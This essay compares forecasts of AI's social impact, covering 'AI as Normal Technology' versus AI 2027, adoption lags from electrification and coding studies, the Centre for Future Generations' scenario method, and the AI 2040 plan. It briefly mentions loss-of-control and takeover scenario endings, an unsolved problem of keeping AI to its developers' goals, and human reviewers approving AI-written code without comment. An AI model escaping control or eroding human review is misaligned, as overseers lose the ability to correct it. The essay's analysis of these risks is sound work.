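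Adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still relied on statistical techniques that are decades old. They also describe a sepsis-prediction tool from the medical software company Epic that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected what doctors already suspected. Hospitals have good reason to be cautious about the next such tool, even if it uses a much better model.

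Slow adoption can also hold back the technology itself. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but safety limited how fast companies could put them on real roads, and the process took more than two decades.

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan notes that the profession is projected to grow for decades, and he doubts that this is because radiologists still beat AI at any particular skill. If he is right, Hinton's forecast about the technology could have been correct and his advice to stop training radiologists still wrong.

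### A forecast of the lag

Narayanan and Kapoor forecast the second factor in the first section's calculation, the chance that an effect follows in time once the technology exists. They say their argument would hold even if AI research could go arbitrarily fast. In September 2025, in a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they told readers disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 that one weak release was no reason to agree with them, just as a breakthrough the next day would be no reason to disagree.

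In their May 2025 follow-up, *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. Part of their reasoning is that once tasks are automated, they become cheap and people move on to others. If AGI is defined as AI that can do all economically valuable work, the tasks it must be able to do therefore keep changing.

Narayanan and Kapoor give no probabilities, though they describe gradual change as their median outcome. When members of the *AI 2027* team ask them what 2027 will look like, they say it will be much like 2025. They decline to write scenarios for 2035 or 2045 because they think people's choices could still lead to radically different futures. That is a respectable reason, but the lack of scenarios makes their forecast hard to score, since "decades" could mean twenty years or sixty.

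"AI as Normal Technology" also calls the core of its thesis almost tautological. It is hard to dispute that AI affects society when people use it, and that this gives governments and firms chances to intervene. But it doesn't follow that use will take decades to spread. That is a separate, empirical claim, and the paper's forecast depends mostly on it.

Two of the predictions in "AI as Normal Technology" are easier to check. The paper predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. It acknowledges that both predictions need more precise wording, because it doesn't settle how large a lead would count as meaningful.

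### Electric motors and factory floors

The main historical evidence is the electrification of American factories. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. The economic historian Paul David found that electric power took nearly 40 years to show up clearly in productivity statistics.

The motors worked well long before that. A typical factory around 1900 had one large steam engine that drove closely packed machines through overhead shafts and belts. Newport explains in *On the Dynamo and Email* that owners often just replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the rest. This saved them from shovelling coal but changed little else. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own small motor, which let them arrange the floor around the order of the work. That required different buildings, more independent workers and new ways of hiring and training,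 which firms had to discover by experiment.

In 1909 electricity still supplied only 25% of the energy that factories used, according to the blog post *AI's three stage revolution*. Paul David and Gavin Wright estimated that productivity growth rose from 1.5% a year in 1899–1914 to 5.1% in 1919–1929. Steam took even longer to raise productivity. The IMF (2025) cites Nicholas Crafts's finding that its gains came only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his engine. Steam-powered industries were at first too small a part of the economy to have much effect on overall productivity.

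It's unclear how these delays apply to AI, because their length depends on the starting date. Electricity took about 90 years if we count from Michael Faraday's dynamo of 1831 instead of Edison's power station of 1882. For AI, the equivalent of Edison's power station might be the release of ChatGPT in 2022 or a system that doesn't exist yet. A forty-year lag from 2022 would end in 2062, but it would end later if the important invention is still to come.

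The 40 years also cover only one effect of electricity, the one on factory output. Electric trams had replaced horses on most American street railways by about 1902, so people in cities felt the change long before economists could see it in factory output. Factory owners also waited because they didn't want to scrap buildings and shafts that still worked. AI mostly runs on computers and networks that firms already have, although new data centres take time to build.

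The LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology* makes a more general objection, that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, this does not make AI continuous with past technologies. The factory figures partly support the objection. An observer in 1914 would have seen slow, steady growth and might have expected it to continue, but the rate was about to more than triple.

### Users, hours and revenue

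The two camps disagree even about how fast AI is spreading now. Those who think it is spreading fast usually cite how quickly ChatGPT reached 100 million users. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of these users were trying it out of curiosity, and that a year later the number had apparently only doubled. They distinguish deployment, which gives people access to a product, from diffusion, which depends on how much people use it and for what.

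In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out, 40% of American adults used generative AI. Only 20% had used personal computers three years after those reached the mass market. But the 40% used AI for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours, which Narayanan and Kapoor say would raise labour productivity by less than one percentage point. Personal computers were also expensive, so the people who bought one probably meant to use it.

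They also cite a figure from ChatGPT. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, less than 1% of users used them on a given day. But some lags can end quickly. Use of the thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 chose automatically when to think, so users didn't need years to learn new habits.

By 2026 the evidence of rapid adoption was much stronger. More than a billion people used AI, and by spring OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of about $60 billion. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, Lifland argued that this growth should count for far more than anecdotes about firms struggling to use AI. The blog's author replied that the revenue was extraordinarily high for such a young technology, but low for models as capable as their benchmark scores implied. Both points seem right. Revenue is better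 evidence than a count of users because customers can stop paying, but it doesn't measure how much they benefit from AI.

### From written code to software in use

Programming offers the best evidence of what people gain from AI, since they use it more heavily there than almost anywhere else. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI tools. That result is now largely outdated. METR's later estimate, mentioned above, was a gain of 4 to 20%, and other studies found gains of 35 to 40%. The average effect across all programmers was smaller at first, because many used AI little or badly. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports a gain of 3.6% by the end of 2024, all of it among experienced programmers.

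*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, merged when the team accepts it. The company did not limit its developers' spending on AI tools, and by the end of the study it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

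The company nearly doubled its output in the tenth month. The announcement made little difference. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing as they gained experience. After the researchers adjusted for changes that affected everyone, it reached about 1.5 times its earlier level. The added pull requests were larger, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that the company later had to undo did not rise.

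Ten months is a long time for an executive with a target, but very short compared with the electrification of factories. He and his colleagues regard the company as close to ideal for AI, so other firms will probably take longer. Even there, AI helped most in code repositories created since 2022 and barely helped in older ones. Factories followed much the same pattern, because it is easier to build around a new tool than to fit it into something designed for the old one.

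A larger study looked at what happened after the code was written. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines, to agents that work alone. These are the combined effects of all the tools:

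| Output | Multiple of its earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (numbered versions for users) | 1.3 |

Commits therefore rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the study includes commits from agents that work alone but counts those agents as adding nothing to releases, which they can't publish themselves. Without those agents, commits still rose by about 140%, far more than releases.

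The explanation Demirer and colleagues favour is that people still have to do other parts of the job, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They fitted a simple model in which each stage combines the work it receives from the previous stage with human effort. If both equal 1 before AI, the fitted values give

output = (0.75 × work received^(−3) + 0.25 × human effort^(−3))^(−1/3)

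If AI makes code free and unlimited but human effort stays at 1, the first term shrinks to zero. Output at the next stage then can't rise above 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59, an increase of 59%. Human effort limits each later stage in the same way, so after the five steps from lines of code to releases, the increase is only about 9%.

The model is very simplified, but it shows what the dispute is about. Releases in fact rose by 30%, and newer tools made this possible by also helping with later stages. Claude Code users published 29% more releases, while releases by users of two rival coding agents barely rose. If AI keeps moving into the later stages, the earlier estimates will understate its effect.

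More releases don't necessarily mean more software that people want. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, and the share with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. People may need more time to find the good ones. These figures also leave out software that companies write for themselves, which could account for much of the benefit.

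The two studies disagree about why developers' gains from AI grow. He and colleagues found that the gains grew as developers used AI more, and were not clearly larger after the release of any of three leading models. Demirer and colleagues attribute the growing effect of coding agents mainly to better models, not to practice. This matters for dated forecasts because if practice matters most, a model's release date is a poor guide to when its benefits will appear, whereas benefits from better models should follow fairly quickly. Neither study can settle the question, partly because He and colleagues could not see which model each developer was using.

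Outside programming, the effects on employment are still small. This fits what Narayanan and Kapoor expected, but it is weak evidence for their view because *AI 2027* didn't forecast mass unemployment by now either.

### When AI does the reorganising

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits apply to its progress. A firm doesn't have to rebuild its offices to take on a new employee, so if AI could learn a job as well as a good recruit, most of the adjustment that factories took decades to make for electric motors might be unnecessary. A sufficiently capable AI might also plan the remaining changes, which an electric motor could not do.

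The company He and colleagues studied offers a small example of AI helping to remove an obstacle it had created. Once AI was writing most of the code, human review became the bottleneck, and each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to check. Within months of the mandate, automated reviewers were covering more pull requests than people were, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The rate at which changes were reversed stayed flat, but a few months of that data can't show whether the company still understands its own code, so problems may appear later.

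Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many obstacles lie outside the AI and would remain even if it improved its own design. American air traffic control still uses mid-20th-century technology, although the harm from the delay is obvious. New drugs and economic policies have to be tested on people, and societies limit how fast anyone may do that.

They also doubt that a company could build such a capable AI in the laboratory. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this view with *AI 2027*, in which superintelligence develops in relative isolation. Narayanan and Kapoor think each advance depends on what developers learn from real use, so slow adoption would delay the milestone as well as its effects. A forecaster therefore can't safely estimate the milestone's date separately from the lag before its effects.

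"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. Its case is weakest for effects that don't require wide adoption. An AI company that uses a new model for its own research has already deployed it, without having to persuade outside customers. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic did not require hospitals or courts to change their procedures. A government could also use AI in secret for hacking or war. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and different dynamics.

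The lag between an AI milestone and its effects on society could easily be decades for the way courts work and close to zero for the balance of power between two AI companies. A forecast that gives one figure for "the impact of AI" will be badly wrong about at least one of them.

### What each side says would change its mind

In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, but found none. The workshop led to a joint statement that November, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, by Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), including Kokotajlo and Lifland.

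Both sides agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI". That term means AI that can learn, adapt and work with others at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that if anyone develops and deploys such a system within the next decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. In their September guide, they had also said that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They thought the field was nowhere close to that. METR's findings at Anthropic a year later make that judgment hard to defend, though they don't show that recursive self-improvement has happened.

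The joint statement in Asterisk gives no equally clear condition that would count against *AI 2027*, but the scenario implies one. If AI took over most of the work of AI research and progress hardly accelerated, because it still depended on slow experiments or real-world data, the scenario's central mechanism would be wrong. Lifland predicted on Second Thoughts that plenty of evidence would appear before strong AGI arrived, but worried that none of it would be obvious enough to change people's minds.

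Some of the statement's shared expectations already look doubtful. Both sides thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that early in that year AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, so the second expectation has already failed if mathematics counts as science. The *AI 2027* side has also revised its view of the first, since its November forecast gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

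Other expectations cannot be checked yet. Both sides thought that people would still be doing most jobs in early 2029, and that even at the end of that year AI might not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website. The *AI 2027* forecasters thought such failures would probably disappear within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

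Narayanan and Kapoor warn against looking for a position halfway between the two views, because each depends on a different account of how technology changes society. They expect that if their own view is wrong, it is wrong as a whole. Suppose a planner gives each view a 50% chance of being right, and the probability that strong AGI would have a large effect on jobs within three years is 60% on one view and 2% on the other. The planner should then put the chance at 31%. But if one view implies a lag of two years and the other a lag of thirty, a plan built around the average of sixteen would be too late if the first view is right and too early if the second is.

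## Sets of scenarios without probabilities: the Centre for Future Generations and government foresight

Many government planners use a method called foresight. They write several very different futures, decline to say how likely each one is, and look for policies that would work tolerably well in all of them. Even giving two views of AI a 50% chance each would be a forecast, so they avoid doing that. Defence ministries and energy companies have used foresight for decades.

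In July 2025 the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, published *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*, a set of five scenarios with two endings each and no probabilities. A set like this can stop a planner from preparing for only one future, but it can't show how much to spend on each. CFG's scenarios vary how capable AI becomes and who controls it, but not how quickly people put it to use, a gap that matters a good deal for society.

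### From a list of factors to a few stories

CFG used morphological analysis, a method the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s. A planner lists the factors that could shape the future, gives each a few possible values, and treats every combination as a possible world. She then throws out the combinations that contradict themselves and, from the rest, picks a few that differ in useful ways.

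The British Government Office for Science used five factors for its AI scenarios for 2030, which first appeared in October 2023. Here they are with three invented values each:

| Factor | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Capability | Stalls; improves steadily; leaps ahead |
| Ownership and access | One company; a few companies; anyone |
| Safety | Good controls; patchy controls; no working controls |
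| Use | Rare; helps most office workers; replaces most office workers |
| Geopolitics | Cooperation; rivalry; open conflict |

One value from each row makes a world, so there are 3^5 = 243 of them. It is quicker to check the values two at a time. Five factors form ten pairs, and each pair of factors has nine pairs of values, so there are 90 to check. For n factors with k values each:

worlds = k^n

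pairs of values = n(n − 1)/2 × k²

With ten factors of three values, the planner would check 405 pairs instead of reading 59,049 descriptions.

Ruling out one pair of values removes many worlds. AI that stalls early is very unlikely to replace most office workers, so a planner could drop that pair and the 27 worlds that contain it, one for each combination of the other three factors. She might also rule out good safety controls in a world where anyone can download the best models, since users could remove the controls. That pair also appears in 27 worlds, but she has already dropped three of them, so 192 remain.

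The rule about downloadable models is an engineering judgement, and a planner who gets it wrong will exclude futures that could happen. One story in CFG's *The future of AI* illustrates the uncertainty. A fictional company releases a powerful model with safeguards against tampering, which hold at first, but outsiders break them in December 2027.

### CFG's nine questions

CFG began with 25 factors, although its published list has only 22. It dropped those that mainly caused the others or followed from them, and turned the remaining nine into yes-or-no questions. The answers for December 2026 show roughly where the world stood:

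| CFG's question, shortened | December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Can AI agents reliably do routine office tasks with several steps? | Probably, at least in software |
| Can they speed up all of AI research at least threefold? | Not on METR's estimate of 1.7 for Anthropic |
| Are safeguards good enough to prevent misuse on a huge scale? | Unknown |
| Is there a way to keep AI to its developer's goals once people can't judge its work? | No |
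| Is the US less than a year ahead of China? | Yes, at about seven months |
| Is one developer at least a year ahead of the rest? | No |
| Can anyone download a model trained with over 10^27 operations? | Unclear |
| Have the US and China both launched huge projects to win an AI race? | Arguable |
| Do at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have a binding agreement to limit powerful AI? | No |

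Nine yes-or-no questions give 2^9 = 512 combinations. CFG went through pairs and triplets of answers and discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It gives four examples, and its reasons for discarding them differ a lot.

Only one example comes close to a contradiction. CFG reasoned that one developer can't be a year ahead of everyone while the US is less than a year ahead of China, unless there is an international agreement. Any two of these answers can hold together, so CFG also had to check triplets. The contradiction also depends on which country the leading developer is from. If a Chinese company led by a year, the US would be behind China, and therefore still "less than a year ahead".

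CFG also ruled out an arms race without automated AI research, because it thought governments would not treat AI as a security priority until AI research was automated. That is more doubtful, since governments can start racing when they only expect automation.

CFG also discarded worlds with neither automated AI research nor a solution to the alignment problem, the problem of keeping AI to its developer's goals. The world had neither in December 2026. CFG thought this combination didn't need a separate scenario because alignment mattered less while AI was weaker, not because the combination was impossible.

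Finally, CFG left out powerful open models that nobody misuses on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse seemed more relevant to policy and it wanted to limit the number of stories. (The code it prints for this rule describes open models with failed safeguards, the opposite case, which is presumably a slip.)

Together these four rules would leave 210 of the 512 combinations. Excluding only the near-contradiction would leave 448. CFG may have applied other rules too, but it reduced hundreds of worlds to about ten mostly by grouping similar ones and judging which mattered to policymakers. It had expected to end up with about ten because more would overwhelm readers.

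| Scenario | AI progress | Endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Hits technical limits | A Bright Winter; Decentralised Mayhem |
| Big AI | Steady, led by a few companies | The Agent Economy; Silicon Blackmail |
| Diplomacy | Fast until a major AI incident | Licensed Utopia; Unstable Pause |
| Arms Race | Fast, with state backing | Hot War; Multipolar World |
| Take-off | AI automates AI research | The Cognitive Revolution; Loss of Control |

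CFG wrote each story year by year, and some stories share an opening up to the event that separates them. Twenty outside experts commented on the drafts. Arms Race originally led to war, but some of the experts thought a long, cautious rivalry was also possible, so CFG gave it both endings.

Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the 20, and CFG used *AI 2027*'s projections of computing power as a rough upper limit. Fast AI progress in both works therefore doesn't represent two independent opinions.

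### The missing factor

Two of the factors that CFG dropped directly measured AI's effect on society: more than a billion people using AI every week, and a rise of at least five percentage points in American unemployment. CFG classed both as consequences of the technology and of competition between developers. It then decided how society would react in each scenario, so the set never systematically combines fast technical progress with slow adoption, or the reverse.

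Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption is the main thing to vary. The British scenarios included use as a factor. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", businesses widely adopt fairly narrow systems, which causes a public backlash. In "AI Disappoints", firms struggle to use AI, and its abilities have improved only a little by 2030.

Events since April 2025, when CFG stopped adding material, have contradicted some parts of the Plateau scenario but not others. In Plateau, AI companies run out of good training data, investors lose interest, and progress has largely stalled by late 2026. A European company almost catches up with the American and Chinese leaders by the end of 2025. None of this happened. But CFG also assumed in Plateau that AI would take years to enter complicated business processes and that coding agents would be routine in software teams by mid-2026, and both assumptions still look about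 right.

By December 2026 the technology looked more like CFG's fast scenarios, but much of the economy still looked like Plateau. A planner who had dropped Plateau because its technical assumptions failed would have lost the scenario that best described how slowly firms change.

CFG also included scores on RE-Bench, the set of AI research problems used in *AI 2027*'s forecasts, in its scenarios. The best score was 0.75 in 2024. CFG expected it to rise by only 0.05 to 0.1 a year in the gradual scenarios, but to reach 1.21 by the end of 2025 in Take-off. Epoch AI reported a result of 1.13, much closer to Take-off. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI's starting score was lower than CFG's, but the scenarios offer no better test. CFG called these figures descriptions of its scenarios and thought the differences between them mattered more than any single value.

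AI has also already advanced beyond the "AI Disappoints" scenario, four years before its date. The British scenario that looks closest to the present is "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", in which a very general system is hard to test across all its uses. In early 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, used a simpler set of four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates up to 2030. It considered all four plausible. These scenarios are easier to check against events than CFG's stories, but governments have to work out the social effects themselves.

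### What "plausible" means

CFG discarded some worlds as implausible without defining the word. In practice, "plausible" seems to mean that neither the team nor its experts found a step they thought could not happen. That standard is easy to meet, and the result depends on whom CFG asked. "Plausible" can't mean "likely", because if the 210 combinations allowed by CFG's four published rules were equally probable, each would have a chance of less than half a percent, and a story that adds named companies and dated cyberattacks is less likely still.

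The word "plausible" can also describe almost any probability. According to Sarma and colleagues, *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a 2025 report co-written by the CFG researcher Bengüsu Özcan, concluded that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. Someone who gives AGI a 5% chance by 2040 and someone who gives it 95% could both agree with that conclusion.

Readers can infer probabilities from scenarios even when none are given. Six of CFG's ten endings follow fast AI progress, so a reader could easily conclude that fast progress has about a 60% chance. Tetlock and Lebow's experts made a similar mistake when they rated violence as more likely after dividing it into types. CFG does make one claim about likelihood, in a key takeaway that begins "Non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely", and it says there is no business-as-usual scenario.

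A more useful definition would tie plausibility to a decision. Suppose preparing for an event costs c and would prevent a loss of L if the event happened. The preparation is worth its cost, on average, when

p > c / L

If a precaution costs $10 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion, it is worth paying for when the chance of that loss is above 1%. A planner only has to judge whether the chance is above 1%, not whether it is 3% or 8%. A future that is too unlikely to justify an expensive new agency can still justify a cheap telephone line between two governments.

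### The dispute over probabilities

CFG considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it. It wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that lead to it, without dwelling on which was most probable. Planners often add that a figure such as 20% looks like a measurement when it is a guess. Officials may also prepare only for the future with the highest number.

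This second worry is sensible. Sarma and colleagues warn against planning around futures that merely seem comfortable and probable. They point out that defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Preparing for a hard case often produces tools that also help in easier ones.

Forecasters reply that planners can't rank preparations without probabilities. Imagine a government that can afford to prevent only one of two disasters. Disaster A would cause $1 billion in damage and has a 30% chance of happening, so preventing it saves $300 million on average. Disaster B would cause $4 billion in damage and has a 5% chance, so preventing it saves $200 million on average, and the government should prevent A. If B's chance were 10%, preventing B would save $400 million on average and should come first, even though the written scenarios could be the same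 in both cases.

Some policies avoid this problem because they help in nearly every future. Sarma and colleagues recommend hiring technical experts, building the capacity to test AI systems and tracking what those systems can do. But a government still has to decide how much to spend on these rather than on other things. Sarma and colleagues note that if a possible catastrophe is bad enough, people can use it to justify almost any precaution. The harm from too much caution, such as research that nobody starts, is harder to see. Probabilities put some limit on how far people can take the arguments for and against caution.

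The forecasters also complain that nobody can show a set of scenarios to be wrong if it has no probabilities. CFG never predicted Plateau, so the failure of that scenario's technical assumptions doesn't count against CFG. If CFG had given Plateau a 40% chance in 2025, readers would now have some reason to trust CFG less, and if it had given 10%, they might trust it more.

The forecasters seem to have the better case, mainly because planners already judge likelihood when they choose which scenarios to include and what to fund. The planners' worry about false precision is a good reason to use wide ranges, such as under 1%, 1 to 10% and over 10%. These would be enough for many decisions, and people could still check them over time.

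### Lead times and triggers

As a middle course, Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments use forecasts to decide which scenarios to write, then watch for signs that one of them is happening. They rate trends in computing power, the amount of investment and the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates as fairly reliable signals, and give their lowest rating to specific arrival dates and forecasts of economic effects.

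Dates still affect what people recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises that RAND ran in 2024 about the arrival of AGI. Participants' advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had. Lead time matters because a government with eight years' warning can train inspectors and negotiate a treaty, while one with eight months has to use the staff and laws it already has.

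This fits poorly with a footnote in which Sarma and colleagues say that it makes little operational difference whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030. Three more years may matter little to a long-term research programme, but they could give a government enough time to finish a new welfare system before people need it.

Sarma and colleagues advise against treating their early signs, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, as tripwires that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests whose designers expected them to last for years, and no single result led to a dramatic change in policy. People also disagree at the time about what a result means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

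The drawback of that caution is that a sign is easy to ignore if nobody has committed to doing anything about it, particularly when responding would be expensive or unpopular. One compromise is to commit in advance to a review but not to a particular decision. For example, a government could promise to publish a new assessment within 60 days of AI reaching some threshold.

A sign also has to come early enough. It is useful only if

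time to notice + time to respond < time until the harm

Suppose layoffs take two years to go from the first signs to their peak, and a new benefits system takes three years to set up. A government that waits for the layoffs will have the system ready at least a year after the peak. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend preparing unemployment insurance and retraining programmes beforehand. For dangerous abilities, such as helping to design a pathogen, they recommend responding when a model is shown to have the ability, without waiting for the company to release the model.

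CFG's questions could also serve as signs. The most informative is probably whether AI can speed up AI research threefold, because the answer best distinguishes CFG's fast scenarios from its gradual ones. By METR's estimate for Anthropic, AI was about a third of the way from no speed-up to that threshold by October 2026. A government that wanted to act before Arms Race or Take-off became likely would need a lower threshold, perhaps a twofold speed-up.

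### Scenarios that recommend

Some authors write a scenario to show what people should do. The most detailed example for AI is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race towards superintelligence, and so put it off until 2040. AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The two countries enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", modelled on nuclear deterrence.

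Society still changes enormously in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. World output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, according to a footnote quoted by a reader of the launch post. That works out to average growth of about 70% a year. Only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, and a "Citizen's Dividend" shares out some of the new wealth. The economists in the Chicago survey expected growth of about 3.5% a year even with rapid AI progress, so the two groups disagree far more about AI's effect on the economy than about a few years' delay.

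*AI 2040* is also a conditional forecast. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect governments to adopt Plan A, but it predicts what would follow if they did. Kokotajlo has already changed his mind about how likely governments are to adopt the plan, according to Lawfare, which interviewed him for a podcast.

One way to tell a prediction from a recommendation is to ask why an event is in the scenario and what would justify removing it. Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for predictive accuracy in *AI 2027*, so evidence that China was unlikely to steal an AI model would have been a reason to remove the theft. The agreement in *AI 2040* is there because its authors want one. Evidence that it had only a 2% chance of happening would make the plan less useful, but they could still reasonably recommend it if the alternatives were worse.

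The dates differ in the same way. Larsen (2026) explains in *Plan A*, a post about further research, that little depends on the story's companies resuming the development of stronger AI in January 2030. They could stay paused if they were not yet confident in their security. The plan depends more on whether they can eventually agree about how well they can prevent the theft of AI models. Larsen does forecast that a tenfold cut in computing power for AI research would make the intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. Researchers could find that figure wrong even if no government adopts the plan.

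CFG presents its scenarios "Licensed Utopia" and "Silicon Blackmail" only as possibilities, although the first title sounds like a recommendation and the second like a warning. The AI Futures Project's label is clearer, but readers still have to separate the agreement the project recommends from the growth it predicts.

The AI Futures Project wrote the story partly to test its own plan. It thinks most AI policy proposals prove unworkable when someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed, a test it calls "scenario scrutiny". Publishing the details drew specific objections. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argued that the plan would build up a huge stock of computing power that companies could quickly turn to dangerous research if the agreement collapsed. A reader of the launch post asked why a government that feared superintelligence would leave it to private companies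 instead of taking them over.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. If nobody can write a believable story in which a plan succeeds, the plan probably has a serious problem. But a skilled writer can make a poor plan pass by choosing a favourable turn at every step. Larsen wants people to write rival scenarios for other plans, such as an indefinite halt, limits on the number of AI chips, or a single international project. For a fair comparison, the scenarios would have to start from the same assumptions about the technology and show what happens when China cheats or an American election goes badly for the plan.
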